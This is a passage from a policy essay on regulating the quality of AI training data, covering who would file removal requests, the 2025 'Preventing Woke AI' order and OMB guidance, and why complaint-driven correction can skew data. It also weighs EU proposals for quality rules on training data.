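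Under a law that required only disclosure, the group could not demand anything. It could find out which websites the developer used, complain in public, and publish more pages of its own for the next crawl. The developer would face few decisions and little risk. If the law also required the developer to publish every removal request and its response, the developer could not delete pages quietly, and the people who wrote them could object. This requirement would take little work to meet and would be worth including in any version of the law.

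### Who would use it

Regulated industries would probably file most of the early requests, as they did under the Act. They already pay people to follow what others write about their products, and one deletion could affect the answers that millions of customers get.

Rival developers could file complaints too. A company might send a competitor thousands of them to keep its data staff busy, or dispute a dataset to learn from the reply whether the competitor had used it. xAI told a court that its rivals would want this information. The law could exclude competitors, but it would be hard to exclude a trade association or think tank that they funded.

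Rights holders would use a data-quality law for a different purpose, to get what copyright suits had not yet given them. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) counts more than forty pending lawsuits against AI developers over copyright and other claims. A publisher could argue that pirated copies of its books are unreliable because nobody knows who scanned or altered them, and ask for their removal even if the books were accurate.

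People whom a chatbot has described wrongly have the strongest reason to complain, but they can seldom name a faulty document. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over false statements its chatbot made about him, and Google describes such errors as hallucinations. The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* (2025) likens this explanation to the excuses credit bureaus made before Congress regulated them in 1970. The article also says developers can't trace errors because they keep poor records. Better records would help only where the error came from a false source.

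Political groups would also file complaints. They could say that pages about immigration, abortion or policing lacked objectivity, and whoever wrote the guidelines would have decided in advance how far to accept such claims.

### When the government defines neutrality

The United States already has an example, though only for government purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to GAO, the order is meant to ensure that AI models the government buys prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favor.

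The order gave OMB until November 20, 2025, to issue guidance to agencies on how to apply this, and OMB did so three weeks late. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also require the seller to provide basic documents on how it trained and tested the model, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Sellers generally do not have to hand over a model's parameters. A seller that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

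Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. In 2024 Google's Gemini depicted America's founders and 1940s German soldiers as people of various races, and Google apologized and paused the feature. An official who asks a factual question should not get an answer adjusted to make a social point. The government, like any customer, can specify what it wants to buy, and the order leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else. It also lets them meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing the judgments they have built into their models.

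But the only ideology the order names is one the president opposes. A model that understated racial discrimination would also fail a fair test of neutrality, yet a seller reading the order would worry much more about appearing to favor diversity. Developers usually sell roughly the same model to everyone, so a change made for the government could reach other customers.

The order and the guidance mostly concern a model's answers. A copy of the Act would extend the same dispute to the training data, and OMB might again be in charge, since it wrote both the 2002 guidelines and the AI procurement rules. OMB works for the president, and AI policy can change with the president. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under a copy of the Act, the definition of objectivity could change after a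 developer had assembled a corpus but before it finished training.

### Errors that nobody has a reason to report

Freilich and Price studied a less political failure in "Uncorrected", a 2026 article in the Boston University Law Review. They found that information from the legal system often stays wrong even when everyone acknowledges the mistake. Builders put houses on flood plains that officials have mislabeled, and employers reject applicants over crimes they did not commit. Freilich and Price blame weak public and private correction procedures and institutions that fail to pass corrections to each other. They also think the law relies too heavily on self-interest to expose errors.

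Their last point is a serious problem for a copy of the Act, because removing only errors can still make the data more misleading. Suppose 1,000 pages overstate the herbicide's danger and another 1,000 understate it. The trade group reports the first set and gets 900 pages removed, all justifiably. Nobody reports the second set, because no one makes money from doing so and a farmworker who falls ill doesn't know the pages exist. The developer now trains on 100 pages that overstate the danger and 1,000 that understate it.

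A developer's duty to ensure data quality doesn't have to depend on someone complaining. Philipp Hacker (2021), a German law professor, proposed quality rules for training data that would address poor data and discrimination while leaving room for innovation. He wanted the rules to apply whether or not data protection law covers the data, which would matter here because the herbicide pages may contain no personal information. Hacker found that EU law dealt adequately with only part of the risk, though he assessed the AI Act while it was still a proposal.

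Like Article 10 of the final law, his approach suits a hiring tool better than a general-purpose chatbot. *AI in EU Law* (Hacker, 2026) divides the law into rules for training, for the model and for its output. The herbicide dispute may be easiest to settle at the output stage. A regulator could ask the chatbot 200 questions about the herbicide and compare its answers with what EPA and the World Health Organization have found. This would reveal mistakes in both directions without having to trace them to a web page. Someone would still have to choose the reference answers, and the trade group would want to influence that choice too.
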